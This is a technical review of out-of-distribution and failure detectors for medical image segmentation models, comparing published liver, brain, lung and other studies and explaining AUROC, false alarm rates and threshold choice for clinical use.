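The Mahalanobis distance treats the training scans as one cloud, densest in the middle and shaped like a stretched ball. Medical training sets often combine collections from different hospitals, and Woodland and colleagues found that their liver scans formed separate clusters by source. The average can then fall in an empty space between clusters.

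Suppose six training scans have a single feature with the values −6, −5, −4, 4, 5 and 6, which average 0. A new scan at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, although it resembles none of the training scans. A new scan at 5 matches one of them exactly, yet has a distance of about 1.

The *k*-th nearest neighbour distance avoids assuming any particular shape. It is the ordinary distance from the new scan's features to those of the *k*-th closest training scan:

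OOD score = ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*zₖ*)‖

Here *f* is the encoder and *zₖ* is the *k*-th closest training scan. With *k* = 2, the scan at 0 scores 4 and the scan at 5 scores 1, which ranks them correctly. When *k* is 2 or more, a single odd training scan can't make a similar new scan look normal.

The same problem returns when *k* is large. With *k* = 5, the scan at 0 scores 6 and the scan at 5 scores 10, because the fifth neighbour of the scan at 5 belongs to the other cluster. Woodland and colleagues often got their best results with *k* = 256, although the model had only 337 training scans. At that setting, the score mainly reflects how far a scan lies from the bulk of the training set. The method may therefore have outperformed the Mahalanobis distance in their study more because it avoids a badly estimated covariance matrix than because of how it handles clusters.

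The nearest-neighbour method takes only about 0.02 seconds per MRI scan, even without reducing the features. However, the detector has to store the features of every training scan, which Woodland and colleagues identify as a privacy concern. The Mahalanobis distance needs only the average and covariance matrix of these features, which a developer could supply without releasing data on individual patients.

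Both distances measure unfamiliarity, so they can miss an ordinary-looking scan that the model gets wrong. Zenk and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance was usually the best method for recognising scans from a different source, but not failures. The encoder's output may also not capture what is unusual about a scan. In the classification studies that Hong and colleagues reviewed, the distance worked well for images of the wrong type or body part but poorly for diseases absent from the training data.

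### Generative models

A generative model learns to produce images like those in its training set. A detector can use such a model to recreate a new scan, with the difference between the scan and the copy as the OOD score. If the model was trained only on livers without needles, it should fail to recreate a needle, and that failure adds to the score.

Woodland, Wood and colleagues (2023), in *StyleGAN2-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Imaging*, trained a generative adversarial network on about 153,000 image slices from liver CT scans. Such a network has two parts. A generator turns a list of numbers into an image, and a discriminator tries to distinguish the generated images from real ones. Each improves in response to the other until the generated images look realistic. To test a new slice, the software starts with one list of numbers and adjusts it repeatedly until the generator's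 output is as close to the slice as possible. It then measures the remaining difference. One measure is the mean squared error:

Mean squared error = (1/*n*) × Σ (*xᵢ* − *x̂ᵢ*)²

Here *n* is the number of pixels, *xᵢ* is the brightness of a pixel in the scan and *x̂ᵢ* is the brightness of the same pixel in the copy. Suppose a scan has four pixels with values of 10, 10, 10 and 90, where the last pixel shows part of a metal needle, and the copy has 10 everywhere. The error is 80² ÷ 4 = 1,600.

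The researchers preferred the Wasserstein distance, which compares the images' brightness values as a whole rather than pixel by pixel. For images of equal size, it is the average difference between their values after each image's values are sorted from darkest to brightest. In the example it is 80 ÷ 4 = 20. It ignores position, so a copy with the bright pixel in the wrong place would score 0.

The generator reconstructed brain and lung slices from abdominal features, which left large errors. It could not recreate needles or ascites either, but the scores for slices containing them overlapped much more with those of ordinary liver slices. One likely reason is that a needle covers few pixels, so it adds little to a score for the whole image. Ordinary variation can also cause errors. The normal liver slice that the generator reproduced worst had unusually bright neighbouring organs.

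This detector needs no access to the segmentation model, which is an advantage for a hospital using a closed product. However, training it took a lot of computing, about four days on eight graphics processors. Because it uses no information about the segmentation model, it will also flag unusual features that the model handles well.

Zenk and colleagues tested a version that examines the contour instead of the scan. They used experts' contours to train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. A contour with an abnormal shape should be hard for the network to rebuild. The method could catch a liver contour with a hole in it, but not a smooth, plausible contour that leaves out part of the organ.

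Other generative models estimate how probable a scan is, so that improbable scans can be flagged as unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that these estimates are unreliable for OOD detection. In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows* (2025), Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues attribute the problem to models that work on pixels, which often learn fine texture rather than the content of the image. They instead applied a normalizing flow to the features of an existing classification model.

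A normalizing flow learns a reversible transformation, *f*, that turns the irregular cloud of training features into a standard bell curve. The probability of a new scan's features then follows from where they land on the curve:

log *p*(*x*) = log *p*(*z*) + log |det(∂*f*/∂*x*)|, where *z* = *f*(*x*)

The last term corrects for how much the transformation stretches or squeezes the space around *x*. Suppose a single feature has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in the training data. The transformation *z* = (*x* − 10) ÷ 2 turns it into a standard bell curve, and the correction is log(1/2). Log *p*(*x*) is then −1.6 for a scan with a value of 10 and −6.1 for a scan with a value of 16. Reversing the sign gives an OOD score that is higher for the less probable scan.

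Real features need a more flexible transformation. Lotfi and colleagues built theirs from four coupling layers, each of which leaves one part of the features unchanged and uses it to adjust the other:

*y₁* = *x₁*
*y₂* = *x₂* × e^(*s*(*x₁*)) + *t*(*x₁*)

Small neural networks calculate *s*, which sets the stretch, and *t*, which sets the shift. Since *x₁* passes through unchanged, the software can always recalculate *s* and *t* and reverse the step. The correction for stretching is the sum of the *s* values. Training adjusts these networks to make the training features as probable as possible.

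If the transformation could only stretch, rotate and shift the features, the flow would describe the training data as a single stretched ball, which would make it equivalent to the Mahalanobis distance. The coupling layers let it fit less regular shapes. The flow still depends on the features, so it cannot detect anything the original model left out of them.

### What a hospital needs to run each detector

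Hong and colleagues sort detectors by whether they reuse the existing model, retrain it or add a separately trained one. The difference matters in a hospital because, as Lotfi and colleagues note, regulators may have approved a specific version of a model, which retraining would change. Reusing the model can also be difficult, because distance methods require internal features, which a commercial product may not expose, and a reference set to compare them with. The reference set need not be the original training set, since a study that Hong and colleagues describe used a separate set of in-distribution chest X-rays.

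| Detector | Retraining needed | Access needed | Extra computation | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | No | Voxel probabilities | Very little | Confident errors |
| Temperature scaling | No, but the temperature needs fitting | Voxel probabilities or logits | Very little | Confident errors on scans unlike the held-out examples |
| Energy | No | Logits | Very little | Unfamiliar objects that produce large logits |
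| Monte Carlo dropout | Only if the model has no dropout layers | Control of the dropout layers | Typically 5 to 20 runs per scan | Errors repeated in every run |
| Ensemble | Yes, several models | Each member's probabilities or contours | Several rounds of training and several runs per scan | Errors that all members share |
| Mahalanobis distance | No | Internal features, with their average and covariance in a reference set | Little after reducing the features | Scans that fall between clusters |
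| *k*-th nearest neighbour | No | Internal features, with those of every reference scan | Little | Familiar-looking scans that the model gets wrong |
| Reconstruction error | No, but needs a separate generative model | None | Days of training and a search for each image | Small abnormalities |
| Normalizing flow | No, but needs a separate flow model | Internal features | Training a small network, then little per scan | Anything the features do not record |

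## How well do detectors find the scans on which a model fails?

Detectors usually recognise a scan of the wrong part of the body, but they are much less reliable at finding ordinary-looking scans that a model gets wrong. In tests on liver scans, the AUROC for detecting failed contours ranged from 0.45, no better than guessing, to a perfect 1.00. No method has come first in every comparison. Some of the highest scores come from only a few scans, or from settings that researchers chose because they worked best on the test data.

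The comparisons also differ in what they test. Some test whether a detector finds the scans on which the model fails, while many others credit it for flagging any scan from an unfamiliar source, even one the model handles well. The second kind of test takes less work because experts don't have to draw contours, but it measures protection against silent failures only indirectly.

### Early results

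*A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) tested detectors on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and microscope slides of lymph nodes. The detectors had to reject unrelated images, incorrectly taken images (such as a side view sent to a model for frontal X-rays) and images of conditions the model had never learned. For the chest X-rays, the researchers trained a model on 10 of 14 findings and held back the other four, which included enlarged hearts and collapsed lungs. According to Woodland and colleagues, no method beat random guessing on unseen conditions or artefacts.

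In *OpenMIBOOD*, a later benchmark, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) criticise the choice of data. Some of the unrelated images were everyday photographs, which a hospital system is unlikely to receive, and most tests relied on a single unfamiliar collection. The lymph node slides had no test of unseen conditions.

González and colleagues reported better results for segmentation in 2021. Their model outlined lung damage from COVID-19 on CT scans, and the Mahalanobis distance beat both softmax confidence and Monte Carlo dropout. In 2022 they added the hippocampus, a small structure in the brain, and the prostate, and the distance worked perfectly for both. Woodland and colleagues report that softmax confidence matched it only on the hippocampus, and dropout only on the prostate. Zenk and colleagues point out that the 2022 study mostly tested whether detectors recognised scans from a different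 source, not whether they found wrong contours.

### The liver experiments

In 2023, Woodland and colleagues tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could identify liver MRI scans on which a model's contour failed, meaning that its Dice score was below 0.95. The contour failed on 14 of the 27 scans. The distance reached an AUROC of 0.90 after they used PCA to compress each scan's features to two numbers, compared with 0.51 for the uncompressed features. They also scored 23 scans that physicians had marked as poor in quality, 14 of them because of movement. Eighteen of the 23 lay more than one standard deviation from the average training scan. These scans had no expert contours, so the result links the distance to image quality but not to failure.

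The 2024 study added simpler detectors and three more models, and its results differed from the earlier ones. Two of the models, built on the common network designs Swin UNETR and nnU-Net, contoured the same 352 MRI scans from a second Houston hospital. The table gives the AUROC that Woodland and colleagues reported for each detector at its best setting.

| Detector | 27 MRI scans (14 failed) | 352 MRI scans, Swin UNETR (7 failed) | 352 MRI scans, nnU-Net (349 failed) | 248 CT scans (22 failed) |
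|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Energy | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Mahalanobis distance, reduced features | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Nearest neighbours, reduced features | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.00 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ensemble | 0.96 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

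On the original 27 scans, plain softmax confidence did better than either distance, although the 2023 paper had presented the Mahalanobis distance as the solution. Monte Carlo dropout gave every failed scan a higher score than every good one. On the 352 scans from the other hospital, softmax confidence was nearly useless and the distances did well. Dropout and ensembles had the most impressive results, but there is less evidence for them than for the other methods because Woodland and colleagues tried them only on the 27 scans.

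No detector worked well on CT, probably because the model hardly failed. Its average Dice coefficient was 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so a typical "failure" was a contour that scored slightly below 0.95. Telling a contour that scores 0.94 from one that scores 0.96 is difficult and has little clinical value. The poor CT results therefore do not show that the detectors would miss a serious error.

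The researchers also correlated the OOD scores with the Dice coefficient, which requires no cut-off. A correlation of −1 would mean that Dice fell in a straight line as the score rose. On the 27 scans, the correlation was −0.86 for dropout and −0.77 for softmax confidence. On the 352 scans, the strongest correlation for any detector was −0.14 with Swin UNETR and −0.31 with nnU-Net, and on CT it was −0.28. A correlation of −0.31 accounts for about 10% of the variation in Dice, so the scores were weak predictors of contour quality on the larger sets.

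### Settings chosen on the test scans

Several of these detectors have settings, such as the number of PCA components. Woodland and colleagues tried many settings on the test scans and reported whichever gave the highest AUROC. A hospital cannot choose settings this way for new patients, because it does not know which of their contours are wrong.

The number of components matters a great deal. In the 2023 study, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.90 with two components, 0.70 with four, 0.73 with eight and 0.93 with 256. The best number also differed between models. With 32 components for all four models in the table, the distance would have scored 0.85 instead of 0.93 on the 27 scans, 0.89 instead of 0.96 with nnU-Net on the 352 scans, and 0.56 instead of 0.68 on CT. Only the Swin UNETR score, 0.85, would not have changed.

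Some of the advantage of the best setting is luck. A detector that scored the 27 scans at random would average an AUROC of 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. Woodland and colleagues tried 28 ways of preparing the features for the Mahalanobis distance, and the best of 28 independent random detectors would average about 0.73. Their versions were closely related, so luck probably raised the best score by less than this. Luck alone cannot explain a score of 0.93, but it could easily change which method ranks first, especially since softmax confidence has no setting to tune. The researchers recommend choosing settings on a separate validation set.

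In the 2024 paper, Woodland and colleagues ran each calculation five times on the same scans with different random seeds, then tested whether the averages differed. A p-value below 0.001 therefore means that repeating the calculation would give the same order, but it does not show that a new group of patients would. The 352 MRI scans also came from only 71 people, and six of the 27 came from one person with a large tumour.

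### An AUROC that rests on three scans

The AUROC of 0.98 for nearest neighbours is also fragile, because only three of the 352 nnU-Net contours reached the cut-off. Each of those scans accounts for a third of the result. If one of the three had received a middling OOD score instead of a low one, the AUROC would have dropped by about 0.17. The 0.45 for softmax confidence is just as fragile because it depends on the same three scans.

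When the researchers lowered the cut-off to a Dice coefficient of 0.80, the order reversed:

| Detector, nnU-Net on 352 MRI scans | AUROC at a cut-off of 0.95 | AUROC at a cut-off of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.98 | 0.82 |

For Swin UNETR on the same scans, softmax confidence scored 0.57 at a cut-off of 0.80. Raising the cut-off to 0.95, with the scans and contours unchanged, increased the score to 0.91 but left only one good scan in the comparison group.

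The median Dice coefficient is a fairer cut-off in one respect, because it puts half of the scans in each group. With this cut-off, no detector with usable results scored above 0.67 on the three larger tests. (The paper's nearest-neighbour figures for the median repeat those for the 0.95 cut-off, apparently by mistake.) But the median is a harsh test, because detectors must separate many contours of almost equal quality. A clinic would care most about the 0.80 cut-off, where failures were rare.

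### Failure detection beyond the liver

Zenk and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests of failure detection in segmentation. They trained 25 networks on each of five public collections of three-dimensional scans. Four collections included test scans that differed from the training scans.

| Structure | Training scans | Test scans | Main difference in the test scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour (MRI) | 235 | 100 | More low-grade tumours |
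| Heart (MRI) | 190 | 450 | Scanners from other manufacturers |
| Prostate (MRI) | 26 | 92 | Other hospitals |
| COVID-19 damage (CT) | 160 | 109 | Other hospitals |
| Kidney tumour (CT) | 367 | 122 | None, but many difficult cases |

They avoided the AUROC as their main measure because it requires a cut-off for contour quality and then ignores how far each contour is from that cut-off. A failed contour that the detector misses counts the same whether its Dice coefficient is 0.94 or 0.30. The AUROC also gives no credit to a system that makes fewer contouring errors.

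Their alternative ranks the scans from most to least reliable according to the detector. For each possible threshold, they calculate the average error (1 minus the Dice coefficient) of the scans that the detector would accept, then average over all thresholds. A lower score is better. Suppose three contours each have an error of 0.1 and a fourth has 0.5. If the detector ranks the bad contour last, the average errors for accepting one, two, three and four scans are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, which gives a score of 0.125. If it ranks the bad contour first, they are 0.5, 0.3, 0.23 and 0.2, which gives 0.31. Random ranking would give 0.2 on average.

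By this measure, pairwise Dice between the members of an ensemble did best overall and often came close to a perfect ranking. Pairwise Dice between dropout runs was a close second. On the kidney and COVID-19 scans, the ensemble scored more than 0.1 better than a common baseline, the average voxel uncertainty of a single network. A difference of 0.1 is like raising the Dice coefficient of the accepted contours by 0.1, averaged over all thresholds. The baseline was clearly better than random ranking on only two of the five collections, the heart and prostate scans.

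The measure gives weight to thresholds that no clinic would use, such as one that rejects nine scans in ten. Zenk and colleagues suggest that a user with a definite target, such as an average Dice coefficient of at least 0.9 among accepted contours, could instead compare detectors at the thresholds that meet it. They also repeated the test with a surface-distance measure in place of Dice, and the overall order of the methods barely changed. This suggests that pairwise Dice did not owe its lead to being graded with Dice.

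The study by Zenk and colleagues is stronger evidence than the liver experiments because it covers more organs and more scans, and its measure does not depend on a cut-off. It does not rule out using feature distances to find failures, because Zenk and colleagues reduced the features by average pooling before calculating the Mahalanobis distance, and Woodland and colleagues had found that PCA usually worked better on MRI.

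### Tests with unfamiliar scanners, diseases and organs

Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, tested whether detectors could find scans from unfamiliar sources, rather than scans that a model had outlined badly. They used two models, one that outlined lung nodules on chest CT and one that outlined a tumour of the hearing nerve on brain MRI. They ran six published detectors on 13 sets of scans that differed from the training data in known ways, including six sets with artificial distortions.

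They also designed a deliberately simple detector. It counts how many voxels in a scan fall into each range of brightness, then compares this histogram with those of the training scans. The histogram doesn't record where the voxels are, so shuffling them would not change the scan's score.

The next table shows the share of unfamiliar scans that each detector missed at a false alarm rate of 5%. Guessing would miss 95%. The "singular value" detector compares compressed network features with those of the nearest training scan, and the "pasted anomaly" detector is a network trained to find artificial defects.

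| Unfamiliar scans | Brightness histogram | Singular values | Pasted anomalies | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head CT | 0% | 0% | 12% | 51% |
| Abdominal CT | 51% | 13% | 56% | 93% |
| Chest CT with COVID-19 | 54% | 75% | 51% | 58% |
| Chest CT from other scanners | 88% | 89% | 73% | 90% |
| Brain MRI from other scanners | 0% | 0% | 15% | 66% |
| Brain MRI with glioblastoma | 0% | 0% | 10% | 81% |

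Vasiliuk and colleagues, like many others in the field, call each of these error rates a "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate". They define a "positive" as an ordinary scan that the detector accepts, so a false positive is an unfamiliar scan that gets through. Woodland and colleagues define a positive as a scan on which the model fails, so their false positive is a false alarm on a good scan. A rate of 0.25 can therefore mean in one paper that the detector misses a quarter of unfamiliar scans, and in another that it flags a quarter of good ones.

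Averaged over CT and MRI, the histogram method missed 25% of the unfamiliar scans and the best published method missed 31%. If counting bright and dark voxels is enough to recognise every brain scan from another source, a high score on that test is poor evidence that a detector can recognise unusual anatomy. An even simpler detector, which measured only the volume the model had marked as tumour, missed 1% of the glioblastoma scans.

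Artificial distortions can mislead in a similar way. The network trained on pasted defects missed only 11% of the CT scans with added patches of noise and blur, because these patches resembled its training examples. But it missed 73% of the brain scans with simulated movement, a problem that occurs in hospitals.

Some of the misses in these tests would do no harm. One set contained healthy brains, on which a tumour model should mark nothing. Vasiliuk and colleagues note that such models often do mark nothing, so a detector that rejected these scans would often reject a correct output. Other misses clearly matter, since the researchers found that segmentation quality fell on the unfamiliar collections.

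### Classification models and the 2025 benchmark

Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 detectors on 14 image datasets. All 24 work on a model that has already been trained. The three models in the study classified images instead of drawing contours. One recognised dividing cells on microscope slides of tumours, one identified surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations, and one distinguished Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing on brain MRI.

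They sorted the unfamiliar images by how much they differed from the training images. A far shift is a change to an entirely different setting, such as abdominal MRI scans given to the brain model. A near shift keeps much of the setting but changes something important, such as brains with strokes or large tumours. Average AUROCs on near shifts were 0.53 for softmax confidence, 0.49 for energy, 0.72 for nearest neighbours and 0.79 for the Mahalanobis distance. For the microscope slides, softmax confidence scored 0.56 on near shifts and 0.81 on far ones.

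A model's confidence can be worse than guessing at detecting errors on such images. The instrument model's average confidence in the label "grasper" was 79% for pictures from a familiar operation, but 94% for pictures of robotic instruments from kidney operations on pigs, which it had not been trained on. A threshold on confidence would have accepted the wrong labels before the right ones.

The highest average on near shifts, 0.96, came from a version of the Mahalanobis distance that combines measurements from many layers of the network. Gutbrod and colleagues caution that this figure may mislead, because the early layers respond to edges, colours and other simple features, which often change with the scanner or the hospital. The detector separated cells almost perfectly when the species, tumour type, scanner and institution had all changed, but did much worse on another type of human tumour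 from the same scanner and institution. Unlike most of the other detectors, it also used examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images to learn how to weight the layers.

### What examples of unfamiliar scans add

Developers train most detectors only on familiar scans. With outlier exposure, they also include examples of scans the detector should reject. In December 2025, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan described RF-Deep, a detector that uses this approach, for their model of lung tumours on CT. It takes the network's features from regions around each predicted tumour, and a random forest uses them to classify the scan as familiar or unfamiliar. They report that 20 familiar and 20 unfamiliar examples are enough to train it.

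The researchers compared it with a Mahalanobis distance calculated from the same network's features without any outlier examples, and with a random forest that had the same outlier examples but used handcrafted measurements of shape and texture. The table shows the AUROC for distinguishing each collection from ordinary lung cancer scans.

| Scans to reject | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance | Forest, handcrafted features | RF-Deep |
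|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clots in the lungs | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Chest scans, COVID-19 negative | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Kidney cancer | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Healthy abdomen | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| COVID-19 positive (no examples in training) | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Breast cancer (no examples in training) | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Exposure helped most with other chest diseases. It added little for kidney and abdominal scans, which the Mahalanobis detector already flagged. Exposure alone was not enough, since the forest with handcrafted features did no better than softmax confidence on blood clots. RF-Deep differs from the Mahalanobis detector in both its examples and its classifier type, so the study does not show how much of the gain came from the examples.

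The last two rows show how well the detector rejects kinds of scans that were absent from its training data, and the results are encouraging. The COVID-19-positive scans may have been more similar to the training data than they appear, because they came from the same imaging archive as the COVID-19-negative scans used in training. Three of the detectors performed almost equally well on breast cancer.

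For unknown shifts, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan recommend averaging several forests, each trained on one kind of outlier. This version performed poorly on scans where the model had marked only a small region as tumour, up to about 4 cubic centimetres, missing 69% of those with blood clots and 54% of the COVID-19-negative ones. A forest trained on the matching collection missed 6% and 17%. Knowing in advance which kind of scan will cause trouble therefore helps a lot, but a hospital can know this only for problems it has already met.

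The researchers labelled each scan familiar or unfamiliar according to the collection it came from, and scored detectors against those labels. Marking a lung tumour on a healthy abdomen is an error, so in this study the unfamiliar label usually matches a failure by the model. But a lung cancer scan that the model contoured badly still counted as familiar, so a detector would have been penalised for flagging it.

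### Why near shifts are harder

A far shift changes most of the image. Head CT contains much more bone and much less air than chest CT, so the two are easy to tell apart by histogram. A blood clot or small nodule changes a few thousand voxels in an otherwise typical scan. Any score that averages over the whole scan dilutes this change, and normal variation between patients can easily exceed it.

The segmentation model's features may also leave the change out. During training, a network learns to keep details that help it find its target, such as a tumour, and it may lose others. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that this is why detectors struggled with light surgical smoke. The smoke often drifted across parts of the picture without instruments, which were less relevant to the model's task.

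RF-Deep avoids some of the dilution by analysing only the areas near the supposed tumours. Even so, its scores for scans with blood clots tended to rise with the volume the model had marked (correlation 0.48). A small region gave the detector less of the scan to analyse.

These detectors are weakest on near shifts, which limits how much they can help a reviewer. A physician who opens a contour will immediately notice a far shift, such as a scan of the head instead of the chest, but is more likely to overlook a plausible contour on a plausible scan. Detecting far shifts is more useful when software processes scans before anyone looks at them.

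### Why the best method keeps changing

The comparisons produced five different winners.

| Study | Scans to detect | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Woodland and colleagues | Liver contours below a Dice cut-off | Dropout, softmax confidence or nearest neighbours, depending on the model |
| Zenk and colleagues | Poor contours of five structures | Ensemble with pairwise Dice |
| Vasiliuk and colleagues | Other scanners, diseases, organs and distortions | Brightness histogram |
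| Gutbrod and colleagues | Near shifts in classification | Mahalanobis distance over many layers |
| Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan | Other diseases and organs | Random forest with outlier exposure |

Part of the disagreement comes from the task. Methods that measure unfamiliarity, such as the Mahalanobis distance, do well when the test rewards unfamiliarity.

How an ensemble's disagreement is calculated also matters. Ensembles performed best in Zenk and colleagues' study but were among the worst in Vasiliuk and colleagues' study, where they missed 68% of unfamiliar CT scans and 81% of unfamiliar MRI scans. Zenk and colleagues compared the finished contours, while Vasiliuk and colleagues averaged the disagreement over every voxel. The tasks also differed, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed.

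The amount of training data can also determine how the methods rank. Zenk and colleagues found that random forests trained to predict contour quality beat simple averaging on most collections but failed badly on the prostate, where they had only 26 training scans. Woodland and colleagues suggest that dropout suits large, easily identified organs such as the liver, but dropout with pairwise Dice also did well on tumours and hearts, which indicates that size does not fully explain when dropout works.

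Results from everyday photographs are a poor guide to which detectors work best on medical images. Gutbrod and colleagues found that methods based on a model's output did best on photographs, but methods based on its internal features did best on medical images. They think this may be because medical images vary less and fall into fewer classes, which keeps the features of familiar images close together, but they have not tested this explanation.

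A hospital would therefore have to compare detectors on its own model and its own patients. The liver study found seven contours below 0.80 in 352 scans. At that rate, the hospital would need about 2,500 scans to collect 50 failures, and an expert would have to draw a reference contour on every scan.

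## How many false alarms would a detector raise in a clinic?

Most of a detector's flags can be false alarms even when its AUROC is good, because serious failures are rare. About one in 20 flags from one of the better detectors in the liver experiments would be right. Researchers at Stanford University set a system that checks a brain haemorrhage detector to raise few flags. Their figures imply that about half of its flags would be right where haemorrhages are uncommon, but it would flag only about a quarter of the detector's errors.

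### One right flag in 20

Woodland and colleagues tested a Swin UNETR liver segmentation model on 352 MRI scans. It failed on seven of them (2%), with failure defined as a Dice score below 0.80. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.85 for these failures, but at the threshold for catching 90% of them, its false alarm rate was 34%.

Suppose a hospital runs this model and detector on 1,000 scans, and the model fails on 20 of them. The detector flags 18 of the failures and misses two. It also flags 34% of the 980 scans on which the model succeeds, raising 333 false alarms. Only 18 of the 351 flags, about 5%, are correct. A clinic that contours 20 scans a day would see about seven flags a day, and roughly one correct flag every three days.

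The general formula needs three numbers: the model's failure rate *p*, the detector's sensitivity *s* and its false alarm rate *f*.

Share of flags that are right = (*p* × *s*) ÷ [*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

The table applies the formula to a detector that catches 90% of failures.

| Model's failure rate | False alarm rate 34% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% right | 8% | 15% | 48% |
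| 2% | 5% | 16% | 27% | 65% |
| 10% | 23% | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 30% | 53% | 79% | 89% | 97% |

For half of the flags to be right, the false alarm rate has to be about as low as the failure rate. None of the liver detectors had a rate close to that low when failures were rare. Temperature scaling with the nnU-Net model had the lowest false alarm rate on the 352 scans at the 0.80 cut-off, at 14%. If that model also failed on 2% of scans, about one flag in nine would be right.

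A scan without a flag is less likely to be a failure. In the example, two of the 649 unflagged scans are failures, so the chance of failure falls from 2% to 0.3%.

The number of false alarms also depends on the standard for failure. *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation* (2026) treats an outline as failed only if its Dice coefficient is below 0.50, but notes that some clinical uses need a higher standard. A lenient standard counts fewer outlines as failures, so more of the flags are false. Some of those false alarms would still be useful. All but one of the 352 liver contours fell short of the stricter 0.95 cut-off, so a physician who responded to a "false" alarm would usually find something to adjust.

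How much a false alarm matters depends on what would happen without the detector. A physician should check every contour before radiotherapy anyway, so a false alarm takes up extra attention. In a research project with thousands of old scans, nobody could check every contour, so reviewing a third of them to find 90% of the failures would save a lot of work. Woodland and colleagues also suggest this second use.

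### Why a good AUROC does not mean few false alarms

Unlike the AUROC, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) depends on how common failures are. It averages the share of flags that are correct across all levels of sensitivity, and a detector that guesses at random scores about the same as the failure rate. The Mahalanobis detector with an AUROC of 0.85 had an AUPRC of 0.13, well above the 0.02 expected from guessing but far below a perfect score of 1.

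The AUPRC can mislead when failures are common. On the test where the nnU-Net model failed on 349 of 352 scans, softmax confidence ranked the scans no better than guessing, but its AUPRC was 0.99 because almost any flag would have been right.

The AUROC also covers thresholds that a clinic would never use. On the scans with seven failures, the best nearest-neighbour detector had a slightly higher AUROC than the Mahalanobis detector (0.87 against 0.85), but it raised more false alarms when set to catch 90% of failures (43% against 34%). A version of the Mahalanobis detector with 256 components had an AUROC of only 0.75 but a false alarm rate of 32%.

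*Beyond Uncertainty* (Pham, Cao and Huynh, 2026) reports a similar reversal in surgical video. Its monitor is designed to detect frames on which a model has outlined the instruments badly. It uses the model's confidence, the shape of the outline, changes between frames and image quality. The model failed on 14 of 825 ordinary frames, or 1.7%. The monitor had a higher AUROC than entropy alone (0.88 against 0.76) but a lower AUPRC (0.47 against 0.64). All the frames came from three operations, so these figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the monitor's AUROC ran from 0.48 to 0.99.

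### How to choose a threshold

A hospital can set the threshold using only scans that the model handled well. For a false alarm rate of 5%, it scores these scans and puts the threshold just below the highest 5% of the scores. This controls the false alarm rate but not the share of unfamiliar scans that the detector catches. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma and Lin, 2024) reports that thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar inputs also accepted between 60% and 96% of unfamiliar ones on a standard benchmark.

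To set the detector's threshold for 90% sensitivity, the hospital needs scans on which it knows the model failed. Woodland and colleagues had seven such scans for the model in the example, and they used the scores of those same scans to calculate the false alarm rate. A sensitivity of exactly 90% is impossible with seven scans, since detecting six gives 86% and detecting all seven gives 100%.

Seven failures are also too few to estimate reliably how many future failures a detector would catch. Even if a detector with a fixed threshold caught all seven failures in a new test, its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 65%, because a detector with that sensitivity would catch seven out of seven about 5% of the time (0.65⁷). To be 95% confident of a sensitivity of at least 90%, the hospital would need the detector to catch 29 failures out of 29. At a failure rate of 2%, finding 29 failures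 would take about 1,450 scans with expert contours.

The failures used to measure a detector's sensitivity should come from the hospital's own patients and scanners. A threshold that catches livers surrounded by fluid may miss livers with a faint boundary, so its sensitivity depends on which problems occur at that hospital.

*SCOUT* (2026) describes software that finds tissue on digitised microscope slides and flags slides for review. The researchers chose each threshold on one collection of labelled slides, sorted into groups, and applied it unchanged to a second collection.

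| Setting | Failed groups caught, first collection | Failed groups caught, second collection | Slides flagged, second collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer flags | 50% | 62% | 31% |
| More flags | 83% | 95% | 71% |

Sensitivity rose by 12 percentage points between the collections at both settings. The method's statistical guarantee limits the share of all groups that fail without a flag, not the share of failures that the software misses. If a model fails on 2% of scans, a detector that never flags anything would satisfy a limit of 5%.

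### When a new scanner shifts every score

A new scanner or software update can raise or lower the OOD scores of all scans, just as an upgrade tripled one mammography tool's recall rate. Suppose OOD scores average 0.20 for good scans and 0.36 for failed scans, and both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. The hospital has set the threshold at 0.30.

| Change in every score | False alarm rate | Sensitivity |
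|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 88% |
| Up by 0.05 | 16% | 99% |
| Down by 0.05 | 0.1% | 58% |

The AUROC is 0.99 in all three rows, because adding the same amount to every score leaves their order unchanged. Staff would probably notice the upward shift because it produces so many flags. The downward shift produces fewer flags, so it would look like an improvement.

Real shifts can be far larger. In the liver study, the uncompressed Mahalanobis distances were about a million times larger on another hospital's scans than on the training scans, so a threshold based on the training scans would have flagged nearly every new scan, good or bad. Even with compressed features, the threshold has to be set to suit the new scans.

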